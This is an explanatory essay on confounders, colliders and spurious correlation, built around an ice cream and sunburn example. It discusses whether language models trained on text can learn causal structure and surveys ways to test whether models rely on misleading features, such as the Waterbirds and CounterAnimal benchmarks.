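An analyst can measure the weather perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion because of how cases got into the dataset. Suppose that on the diary's 500 hot days, the resident writes a social media post whenever there is ice cream or sunburn to mention, and an analyst collects the posts.

| | All hot days | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunburn with ice cream | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
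| Sunburn without ice cream | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

In the posts, ice cream seems to protect very well against sunburn. Every post comes from a hot day, so temperature can't explain the difference. The difference arises because the resident wrote nothing on the 80 hot days with neither ice cream nor sunburn. Ice cream and sunburn both cause posting, so posting is a collider, and collecting only posts holds it fixed.

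The selection is easy to notice in this case because one of the four combinations of ice cream and sunburn never occurs in the posts. Milder selection is harder to notice. If the resident posts on half of the hot days with ice cream or sunburn and on a tenth of the hot days with neither, all four combinations occur. Sunburn then appears in 20% of the posts with ice cream and 56% of those without. The analyst would need some information about days without posts to discover the error.

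The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the medical version, known as Berkson's paradox. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put someone in hospital, hospital patients who have one are less likely to have the other.

Researchers can also create the problem by adjusting for a collider. Cinelli and colleagues discuss a puzzle about smoking in pregnancy. Babies of smokers were more likely to die than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, the babies of smokers were less likely to die. A plausible explanation is that smoking is one cause of low birth weight and that birth defects and malnutrition are others. A very light baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to have one of those other problems, which may be more dangerous than smoking, so comparing babies of equal weight would make smoking look protective.

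### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that made their risk low.

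Asthma affects survival partly by making intensive care more likely. The version of the data that Caruana and colleagues analyse has 46 features per patient, none of which records the care they received. A model trained on it can only learn the combined result of asthma's harm and the treatment's benefit. To decide whether to admit a patient, a hospital needs to know the patient's risk with care held fixed at the level an outpatient would get.

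In other cases, holding such a variable fixed is the mistake. Suppose people burn while queuing for ice cream, so that

- time in the sun = 0.5 × ice cream + noise
- sunburn = 0.4 × time in the sun + noise

A ban would then reduce sunburn, because ice cream has a total effect of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on it. But if the developer includes time in the sun as an input, the ice cream coefficient falls to zero. The mayor needs the total effect of 0.2, while a dermatologist who wonders whether something in the ice cream harms skin needs the direct effect, which is zero.

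More precise data on sun exposure would make this error worse. *Objectively-Assessed Ultraviolet Radiation Exposure and Sunburn Occurrence*, a 2023 study of parents and children, measured each person's daily ultraviolet dose. Each extra unit of dose multiplied the odds of sunburn by 1.26 in parents and 1.28 in children. That dose would be an excellent control for the weather if ice cream had no influence on it. But when people queue in the sun for ice cream, the wait adds to their dose, so adjusting for it would hide the effect the mayor wants to know about.

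The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule because they could read it. Their neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler method. On one dataset, the networks ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But the team assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had picked up the asthma pattern too but let them correct it by changing one weight.

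Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and held out another 4,352 for testing. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also got earlier or more intensive care. As with the diary, testing on the held-out cases could not reveal this, because those patients had received the same kind of treatment.

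The proposed repair is to delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Either is safer than leaving the term alone, but the new value comes from medical judgement, because the data contain too little about asthma patients who went without intensive care. Retraining without the asthma column could be worse than editing the term. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a feature changes what the model learns about correlated ones, so the model might, for example, learn the same misleading pattern from wheezing.

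### Why the records don't settle the choice

Confounders, colliders and variables on the causal path can look the same in the data, which makes it hard to decide whether to hold a variable fixed. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) demonstrate this in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* with four datasets they built, each with a supposed cause X, an outcome Y and a third variable Z. In all four, the slope of Y on X is 1, the correlation between X and Z is 0.7, and the scatter plots of X against Y look alike.

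| What Z is | Slope without Z | Slope adjusted for Z | Correct total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| On the causal path | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Common effect of two hidden causes | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

An analyst who adds Z and sees the slope fall by about half can't tell from the fall alone whether adding Z corrected an error or introduced one. The diary is just as ambiguous. The imaginary town where eating ice cream heats the air would produce the same diary, but there temperature lies on the causal path, so the unadjusted rates are the right ones to give the mayor.

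If Z happened before X, X can't have caused Z, so Z can't be the collider or the variable on the causal path. Many statisticians therefore recommend adjusting for everything measured before the supposed cause.

The dataset with two hidden causes is the exception to this advice. Suppose the kiosk offers a loyalty card in spring, with discounts on ice cream and sunscreen. People with a sweet tooth or fair skin sign up. They get the card before they eat any summer ice cream, but cardholders without a sweet tooth probably have fair skin, so adjusting for the card links ice cream to sunburn. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues report that critics consider this exact structure very rare in practice, and the bias in their dataset is only 0.12. Cinelli and colleagues still warn against adjusting for every earlier variable.

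The case for caution is stronger with variables that affect only the supposed cause. The developer without temperature records, whose slope was 0.48, could add the kiosk's daily price to the model. Suppose the price has a correlation of −0.5 with ice cream, is unrelated to the weather and doesn't affect skin. Cinelli and colleagues' formula for this case gives a new slope of 0.48 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.64, which is further from the true effect of zero. The slope rises because the price accounts for some of the variation in ice cream that was unrelated to the weather, so the weather accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

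Adding the price lowers the model's squared error from 0.77 to 0.69, so a developer who picks inputs by the model's accuracy on test data would include it and get a worse causal estimate.

### The same problem with words

In language data, the variables are words or phrases, and a model might use them to predict whether a review is positive. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) analyses a toy grammar in which every review has three parts: a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "was not", and a description such as "delicious" or "disappointing". Only the verb phrase and the description determine the sentiment.

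A setting called α controls how often each food appears with each sentiment. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, four in five pizza reviews are positive and one in five sushi reviews is. The word "pizza" then predicts the sentiment well, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review. Like the correlation between ice cream and sunburn, this one comes from a common cause, in this case the reviewers' tastes.

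The grammar can also let a word affect sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive reviews call the food "delicious" and half call it "not disappointing", while half of the negative reviews call it "disappointing" and half call it "not delicious". The word "delicious" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so on its own it doesn't predict sentiment. But replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of every review that contains it.

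Eisenstein was responding to Gardner and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. By that standard, "delicious" is as suspect as "pizza" whenever it appears more often in positive reviews. Eisenstein's objection is convincing, because removing all such correlations would require a perfectly balanced dataset, and even then "delicious" would still affect the sentiment. Relying on "pizza" is also riskier, since the model will fail on a site whose reviewers prefer sushi, while the meaning of "delicious" changes much less between sites.

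Eisenstein concludes that separating the two kinds of correlation requires knowledge of the task. A complete causal graph of language is unattainable, but partial knowledge can be enough to rule out some relationships. For instance, replacing one actor's name with another's in a film review should not change the review's sentiment, even if one of the actors tends to appear in better films.

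## Moving from three variables to an internet-size corpus

An analyst can draw the causal graph for temperature, ice cream and sunburn from memory and check each arrow. The text used to train a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word, mentions far too many things for anyone to do this, and the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of things.

### Counting pairs and graphs

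A set of n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair, a causal graph has an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. Three variables have three pairs, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams. Two of these are loops (temperature to ice cream to sunburn and back to temperature, and the same in reverse), so 25 causal graphs remain.

| Variables | Pairs | Causal graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25 |
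| 5 | 10 | 29,281 |
| 10 | 45 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | more than 10 to the power 150,000 |
| 50,000 | about 1.25 billion | more than 10 to the power 376 million |

A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would take about 130 years to check every graph for ten variables. The last two entries are too low because they include only graphs whose arrows follow one fixed order of the variables.

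A model trained to predict doesn't compare these graphs. Their number matters to a person who wants to know which of the model's associations are causal effects, because each graph is a possible explanation. If we ignore effects that exactly cancel, the diary's three columns rule out all but three of the 25 graphs: temperature affects both ice cream and sunburn; ice cream affects temperature, which affects sunburn; or sunburn affects temperature, which affects ice cream. But ruling out the others required a temperature column, and a corpus often lacks one.

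### Correlated pairs and causal pairs

In *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, the essayist Gwern argues that as a network of causes grows, a smaller share of its correlations are causal. A and B can be correlated because A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. Gwern argues that the third explanation covers many possibilities, one for each possible common cause, and that a larger network contains more of them, while "A causes B" remains a single possibility. He therefore disagrees with people's tendency to treat the three explanations as about equally likely.

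Suppose temperature affects every other variable in a dataset, and no other variable affects anything. With three variables, two of the three correlated pairs are causal. With 1,000 variables, 999 of the 499,500 correlated pairs are causal, or 0.2%. With 50,000 variables, the share is 0.004%.

A network with a different shape leads to the opposite conclusion. If each variable affects the next in a long chain, every pair is both correlated and causally related, though mostly through intermediate steps. So Gwern's conclusion depends on the shape of real networks. Gwern proposes a simulation that would generate random networks of increasing size and compare the number of causal pairs with the number of correlated ones, but reports no results and admits to having no proof.

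The essay quotes a comment by Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference researcher, that makes part of the idea precise. Barring coincidences, two variables are correlated if some path without a collider connects them. One affects the other only if all the arrows on some path between them point the same way. Every path of the second type also meets the first condition, so causal pairs can't outnumber correlated pairs. Shpitser is right to add that there are far fewer paths of the second type, but this doesn't imply that there are fewer causal pairs than correlated pairs. In a graph with an arrow between every two variables, every pair is already causal, so the extra paths add no correlated pairs.

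Comparisons with experiments are better evidence. Gwern cites a 1987 analysis by Fraker and Maynard, which checked whether standard regression methods would have found the same effects as randomised experiments on two American job programmes. For one programme, few if any of the 12 regression estimates came reasonably close. For the other, 4 of 12 did. Two programmes are a small sample, but the researchers were trying to estimate causal effects and chose their control variables for that purpose, whereas a model trained only to predict is not optimised to estimate them.

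### Patterns that come from chance or size

Some correlations in a large dataset have no cause behind them. If someone recorded 50,000 unrelated quantities every day, they would form about 1.25 billion pairs, and a few would match closely by luck.

| Days of records | Strongest chance correlation among 50,000 unrelated variables | Correlation of ice cream and sunburn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.57 | 0.48 |
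| 10,000 | about 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.006 | 0.48 |

After 100 days, about 500 of the unrelated pairs would look at least as strongly linked as ice cream and sunburn, but after a million days none would come close. More records therefore get rid of chance correlations, as long as the analyst considers how strong each correlation is. An analyst who only counts the pairs that pass the usual 5% significance test will find about 62 million, however long the records run. The last column stays at 0.48 throughout because of the weather.

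*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) shows that certain patterns must appear in any sufficiently large dataset, even a random one. The paper responds to magazine editor Chris Anderson's 2008 claim that enough data would make theories unnecessary. It uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large something must be before a given pattern becomes unavoidable.

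If 1 marks a day with ice cream and 0 a day without, the eight-day sequence 01100110 contains no three equally spaced days that match. A ninth day always creates such a match. If the new digit is 0, days 1, 5 and 9 match, and if it is 1, days 3, 6 and 9 match. All 512 possible nine-day sequences contain at least one match of this kind. Longer patterns also become unavoidable in longer sequences. A similar theorem about relationships between items shows that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another.

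Larger datasets still contain coincidental patterns, and are guaranteed to contain longer ones. But more data does expose any particular coincidence, since a match on days 1, 5 and 9 is no reason to expect one on day 13. The ice cream correlation is much harder to recognize as spurious because it returns every summer.

Calude and Longo also conclude that most correlations in big data are spurious, by which they mean that the correlation appears in a randomly generated database. This result is weaker than it sounds because their proof counts all possible databases, nearly all of which look random. For instance, fewer than one in 10⁸² sequences of 2,048 zeros and ones can be shortened by 13.6%. But people don't pick databases at random from all possible ones, and a temperature record with warm summers and cold winters is easy to shorten. Their definition also leaves out the type of correlation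 that matters most here, because a correlation of 0.48 over a million days would practically never appear in random data.

*Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (Pawliuk and Waddell, 2017) turns the theorem about acquaintances into a test. In any large network where two items are either linked or not, at least about a quarter of all triples must be uniform, meaning that all three pairs are linked or all three are unlinked. The paper applies the test to 16 votes in the 1984 US Congress, linking any two members who differed on at most a set number of votes. Even at the cut-off that gave the lowest figure, 27% of triples were uniform in the whole Congress, 40% among Democrats and 46% among Republicans. A figure well above a quarter suggests that something other than size produced the pattern. The test can't identify what did, so a network of summer activities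 would pass it as easily as a network of causes and effects.

### What text leaves out

Text often omits a confounder because everybody knows about it, so an analyst can't restore it the way they could restore the diary's temperature column. Someone who writes about eating two ice creams and going home with red shoulders has little reason to add that it was hot, because readers will assume so.

A language model calculates the probability of a passage by multiplying the probability of each word given all the words before it, whereas a causal graph gives the probability of each variable given its direct causes. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues from this difference that language models capture correlations between words rather than causal relationships, and that word order and the distance between words influence a model's causal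 judgements. If most writers mention ice cream before sunburn, for example, that order could suggest to a model that ice cream causes sunburn.

The argument shows that nothing in the training objective requires a model to find causes, but a model could still represent them. Multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it can reproduce any distribution, including one produced by a causal process. A model may also learn that an earlier word makes no difference to its prediction once it has taken a later one into account.

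Writers also describe correlations as causes. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, examined 81,132 abstracts of medical studies in which researchers observed patients without assigning treatments. In 31.0% of the abstracts, the conclusion made at least one causal claim, using words such as "increase" or "lead to". Wang and Yu counted cautious phrasings such as "may increase" as correlational.

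The 31% figure excludes studies whose conclusions made neither type of claim, and including them lowers it to about 24%. Wang and Yu classified the conclusions with a language model trained on biomedical text, which scored 0.89 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Most importantly, they didn't assess the evidence in each study, and some causal claims from observational data are justified, so the figure isn't the share of conclusions that are wrong. The study does show that causal wording depends partly on things unrelated to the evidence. After allowing for topic, study design and journal, authors in Italy and Germany used it more than authors in the United States, and small teams used it more than large ones. When a model learns from such text, "leads to" is therefore not a reliable sign that somebody ran an experiment.

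### Why diverse data is not enough

Variety in the corpus doesn't solve the problem when the weather is missing, although a developer might hope that covering every climate would make the peculiarities of any one place matter less. The diary's numbers show why variety isn't enough.

Half the days are hot in the original town, but only a tenth are hot in a second, cooler town. People in both towns eat ice cream and get sunburned at the diary's rates for hot and cold days. Over 1,000 days, people in the cooler town eat ice cream on 80 hot days and 180 cold days. They get sunburned on about 19.6 of these 260 days, or 7.5%.

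| | Half the days hot | A tenth of the days hot | Model trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburn on ice cream days | 16.4% | 7.5% | 13.4% |
| Sunburn on other days | 5.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Sunburn if ice cream is compulsory | 11% | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Sunburn under a ban | 11% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

The model in the last column was trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, without labels to tell them apart. The lower two figures in that column are what it would predict if the mayor entered "ice cream" or "no ice cream". It predicts 13.4% for an ice cream day, which is too low in one town and too high in the other. This would be right only in a town where 30% of days are hot, the average of the two.

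Collecting more days from the same towns would leave the 13.4% unchanged. Adding more towns would change it to match the new average climate, which might still differ from the climate of the town where someone uses the model. Including that town in the training data is not enough, because the figure would still be an average over all the towns.

Labeling each day with its town would improve the forecasts, because the model could learn that the sunburn rate on ice cream days is 16.4% in one town and 7.5% in the other. But it would still give both mayors the false answer that ice cream roughly triples the risk of sunburn. Continued training after the model is in use has the same limitation. Retraining it on the cooler town's records would replace one spurious correlation with another. The labels do give an attentive analyst a useful clue, because if ice cream were the only thing that mattered,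 the rates on ice cream days would be the same in both towns.

The argument relies on the model having no way to learn about the weather except through ice cream. This is true of the two-column diary, but the main disagreement is over whether it is true of the internet.

### Explanations in the text

One reply is that a corpus contains explanations of why things happen as well as records of what happened. These include textbooks on causal inference, reports of experiments and discussions of this very example. Most people learn that smoking causes cancer by reading about it, without running a trial. To predict such text well, a language model has to learn much of its content, and it could then use that knowledge when someone asks whether banning ice cream would prevent sunburn.

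This reply is strong for ice cream because many authors have explained that example, but for the same reason a correct answer about it is weak evidence of any general ability. The reply is weaker for quantities that nobody has studied, where the model has only the associations and whatever general method it has picked up from other cases. It also depends on the explanations being right, and some are wrong, such as the St. Paul chiropractor's letters about soft drinks and polio.

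A model can also reproduce an explanation without applying it. It might correctly answer a direct question about whether ice cream causes sunburn, but still raise its estimate of the chance of sunburn when a story mentions a cone. That adjustment is right for an ordinary story but wrong for one in which cones are handed out by lottery, and ordinary stories give the model little practice at distinguishing the two cases.

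In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) makes a more general case for optimism, arguing that language models learn causal structure by a method similar to experimentation. During training, the model learns from a huge number of contexts which changes in wording affect what follows and which don't, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time to see whether the result changes.

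The comparison is helpful, but an experimenter chooses what to vary and keeps the rest fixed, while what varies in a corpus depends on the writers and their circumstances. In the diary, for instance, the weather changes along with the ice cream. The method works to the extent that the corpus contains enough passages where the weather is the same, only the ice cream differs, and the text makes this clear.

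### Inferring the weather from other clues

Another reply is that a large network can infer things that the text doesn't state. Place names, spelling and currencies reveal where an author lives, and mentions of beaches, fans and iced drinks reveal that the day was hot. If a model can work out the weather, it no longer has to use ice cream as a substitute.

How much this helps depends on how accurate the clues are. Suppose that half the days are hot and the other words in a post indicate the day's weather correctly nine times out of ten. Among days that appear hot from these clues, the rate of sunburn is 19.5% with ice cream and 14.5% without. Among days that appear cold, the rates are 7.5% and 2.5%. Both groups still have a gap of 5 percentage points, almost half the original 10.8. As with the noisy thermometer, combining several independent clues would shrink the gap.

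Inferring the place is easier than inferring the day's weather, but less useful to the mayor. It would correct the forecasts in the table of two towns but leave the misleading gap within each town. To remove that gap, the model has to infer the weather.

The model also has to represent the right hidden variable. It can learn that some unstated factor connects ice cream, sunburn and iced drinks, but the associations alone don't determine whether that factor causes people to eat ice cream or results from it.

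### Whether compression favours the true structure

A more speculative reply is that compression favors causal structure. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space, so training rewards compact descriptions. Spurious correlations may be shallow patterns that save little space. If so, models may rely more on the true causal structure as they improve, because it explains more of the text with a shorter description.

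Counting the numbers each explanation needs to describe the diary gives this idea mixed support. With only the ice cream and sunburn columns, a direct link needs three numbers: how often people eat ice cream, and the rate of sunburn with and without it. The true explanation needs five: how often it is hot, and the rates of ice cream eating and of sunburn in each type of weather. Both explanations fit the two columns equally well, so compression favours the direct link, even though it is wrong.

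The common-cause description becomes relatively shorter as the weather affects more quantities. For four quantities, it takes nine numbers, while a description with one number for each quantity and one for each pair takes ten. For 40 quantities, the counts are 81 and 820. A varied corpus could therefore push a model towards representing the weather, as the reply suggests.

But compression gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another of the same length. If we describe the three-column diary as coming from the imaginary town where eating ice cream heats the air, the description also takes five numbers and fits as well as the true one. So this reply gives a much stronger reason to expect large models to discover common causes than to expect them to get the direction of every causal arrow right. We can only find out how much real models benefit from growing by testing them.

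### Learning from other people's experiments

The strongest experimental support for the optimists comes from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They found that a model trained only on passive observations can learn how to experiment, provided that the data include experiments done by others and that the model can carry out its own later.

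The simplest setting had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph in each round. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to imitate recordings of the expert. In every training round, they made sure that D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although the two could still be correlated through common causes. They then tested the network on graphs in which D was an important cause of E.

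The network got close to the best possible score. D never affected E in its training data, so it could not have memorised the relationship. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a further test with ten variables, only five mattered in any round, and a cue showed which. The network learned to experiment on only the relevant ones, even in combinations absent from its training data.

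When the researchers let the network only observe, it no longer succeeded, because it had learned a method of finding causes that requires new experiments. In the ice cream example, a model that has read about many lotteries might suggest that the town hold one and interpret the results correctly, but that ability would not be enough to tell it what the two-column diary means.

In another experiment, agents played a game that rewarded them for picking up the odd one out. In training, the correct object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the data which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, while others learned to predict explanations that mentioned colour or texture. When the researchers later gave the unique colour, shape and texture to different objects, each agent mostly chose the object that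 was unique in the feature its explanations had mentioned.

This shows that explanations can resolve an ambiguity in the data, which is good news for models trained on text. But the agents followed whichever feature the explanations named, and nothing in the training data could have revealed a wrong explanation. That is a weakness for a language model trained on thousands of medical abstracts with unsupported causal claims.

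Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of the odd-one-out game in words, in which one of two features determined the answer, and then a round in which a third feature did. The model could succeed only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt, not how it would usually behave.

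From these results, Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models learn passively but not only from observational data. Data from an experiment don't become observational because someone reads about them later, so a corpus with scientific papers and accounts of debugging contains interventions. The researchers caution that confounding is still a problem for passive learners, and that the causal graphs they tested were small and free of loops.

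*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) later studied language models that had learned to use the results of interventions. When the input also contained observational records with a misleading correlation, the models often ignored the interventions or even got the direction of the effect wrong. Removing the records restored the ability immediately. If a user gave such a model both the diary and the results of the lottery, it might base its answer on the diary.

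In the artificial worlds used for training, only about one pair in n was confounded, where n is the number of variables, so trusting the correlation usually gave the models the right answer. In Gwern's picture, by contrast, most correlations mislead. Models trained in a world like that might learn to rely less on correlations, but nobody knows what proportion of the relationships described on the internet are confounded.

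### What robust behaviour requires

A theoretical result also supports the optimists. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to make good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof applies to any training method and any type of network.

For example, suppose that stocking extra lotion is worthwhile whenever more than 10% of residents will burn, and that someone tells the pharmacist in advance about any change to the town. One possible change makes each day hot with probability p. The sunburn rate is then 2% + 18% × p, so a pharmacist who always makes the best decision starts ordering once p passes 44%. If ice cream raised the risk of sunburn, this switching point would be lower when everybody had to eat it than when it was banned. In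 the diary's town it is 44% in both cases, so an observer could learn from the orders alone that ice cream has no effect. Richens and Everitt show that, with enough switching points of this kind, an observer can work out the whole causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the outcome.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under every change in a large family, which includes interventions on all the variables in the environment and random mixtures of them.
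- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Ordering lotion meets this condition, but banning ice cream might not.
- The best decision must depend on the environment, and the result can fail for rare, finely balanced environments.

A causal model can still be recovered from an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible results, but its errors are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and it may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt expect that the third condition can be removed, because it mainly simplifies the proofs.

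The theorem describes what a robust agent must know, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Their result also gives the pessimists an argument. Because the two worlds share the same two-column diary, no training method that uses only those columns can produce a pharmacist who copes with every change in both worlds. For an internet corpus, the question is again whether explanations and reported experiments supply the missing information.

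The theorem also sets a high standard for evidence because it requires success across the whole family of changes, which no practical test covers. A model that performs well after a few changes might have learned only a few useful correlations.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, instead of one goal in many altered environments. It shows that an observer can recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices if the agent sees the environment's full state and is competent at every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance on average instead of competence at every goal, and allows agents that choose partly at random.

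Nayebi's proof uses bets. For example, an agent that will hand out ice cream on 100 days must bet beforehand on whether more than k of those days will end in sunburn. In the diary's town, an agent that understands the situation expects about 11 such days, so it changes its bet when k is near 11. An agent that has mistaken the correlation for an effect changes its bet near 16. By asking about every value of k, an observer can work out what the agent expects its own action to do.

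If the bet covered only a single day, an agent that put the chance of sunburn at 11% and one that put it at 16.4% would both bet against it, because both figures are well below half. Tasks with short horizons therefore don't force an agent to learn accurate effects, but the possible error shrinks as the bets cover more attempts. Next-word prediction rewards accurate probabilities directly, but these are probabilities of what people wrote, which is mostly about days when people chose their own ice cream.

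Nayebi has to assume that the agent's actions count as interventions, and proves that even perfect bets don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. The results also cover only what the tasks test, so an agent that never has to bet on the effects of ice cream can do well on everything else and still treat ice cream as a cause of sunburn.

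## Testing whether a trained model relies on a misleading association

Experiments on a town are slow and expensive, but anyone who can run a model can change one of its inputs and look at the output. This makes it possible to test for a misleading association even in a network whose internal numbers nobody can interpret. The usual test has four steps:

1. Name the suspect feature, such as ice cream.
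2. Collect cases where the feature and the label come apart. The label is the correct answer, here whether the resident burned, so these are the days with ice cream but no sunburn and the days with sunburn but no ice cream.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on those cases with its overall accuracy.
4. Change the feature alone and see whether the output changes.

Suppose the pharmacist has two alarms. The ice cream alarm warns of sunburn on every day with ice cream, and the thermometer alarm warns on every hot day. On the diary's 1,000 days they do as follows:

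| | Ice cream alarm | Thermometer alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 days | 55% | 59% |
| Accuracy on the 554 days when ice cream and sunburn agree | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the 446 days when they come apart | 0% | 26% |
| Share of days on which editing the ice cream entry changes the alarm | 100% | 0% |

(Neither alarm is much use as a forecast, since predicting "no sunburn" every day would be right 89% of the time.)

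The thermometer alarm has no ice cream input, but its accuracy is 59 points lower on days when only one of ice cream and sunburn occurred. This is because 320 of those 446 days were hot days on which the resident ate ice cream and happened not to burn. An accuracy gap is therefore a reason to suspect that a model uses a feature, but it doesn't prove it. Editing the ice cream entry does distinguish the two alarms, because the edit can't change the thermometer alarm's output.

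Editing the ice cream entry measures how that entry affects the model's output, not how ice cream affects sunburn, so it doesn't show that relying on the entry is a mistake. As with "pizza" and "delicious" in the food reviews, deciding which changes are errors requires knowledge of the task. An unchanged output after only a few edits is also weak evidence that the model ignores ice cream, because the model might use it only in combination with something else.

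Naming the feature is the hardest step to do thoroughly, because the other three steps can't reveal a feature that nobody suspected. *UNMASK* (2026) partly automates this step for text classifiers. A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. For each pattern, it also writes a rule that a computer can check as true or false. The method then uses edited texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern.

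### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which became a standard version of this test. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

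The researchers trained a standard image-recognition network to minimise its average error. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. This low accuracy is easy to miss in the average, which weights each combination by its share of the training images. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those images, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still average almost 99%.

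Changes to the training procedure that barely affected the average had a huge effect on the worst combination:

| How the researchers trained the network | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted every training image | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| For a single pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

Guessing would get half of these two-way choices right, so a network that scores 6.7% isn't merely confused by the birds. It is probably following the background. (A method that uses background labels during training raised the last figure to 86%.)

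The fourth step is to put the same birds on a different background, which is possible because they are cut-outs. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) did this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to match one with the other. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. Despite its large and varied training data, it still used the background. It recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water.

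A model that passes the Waterbirds test may still do badly when the data changes in other ways. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare combination, and the worst-group accuracy of one model that had done very well on the original test fell by about 34.7%.

### Changing the surroundings alone

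Pasted birds look artificial, so *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used real wildlife photographs. Its dataset, CounterAnimal, has about 13,100 pictures of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind appears on two backgrounds, the one on which a chosen CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst. That model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% on grass. The other CLIP models tested also did worse on the unusual backgrounds.

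Because the researchers picked backgrounds on which a model had failed, they may also have selected photos that were difficult for other reasons, such as a distant subject or an odd pose. A model could then show an accuracy gap without relying on the background.

Two later studies suggest that this happened to some extent. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid parts of each photo from a CLIP model to find which parts its answer depended on. The model misclassified 32% of the photos with usual backgrounds and 47% of those with unusual ones, but the researchers attributed almost the same share of errors to the background in both sets, about 6% and 7%. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the backgrounds altogether, and for two of the models it tested, the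 gap between the two kinds of photo stayed at around 10 and 6 percentage points.

However, when Agarwal and colleagues changed only the background, they found that CLIP relied heavily on it. They used an image-editing model to place 33 kinds of object in 20 settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average. The drop ranged from zero for some kinds of object to more than 50 points for others. The editing model may also have altered the objects when it redrew the scenes.

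Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used a simpler edit and linked its effect to the training data. They measured how strongly two words are associated by their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

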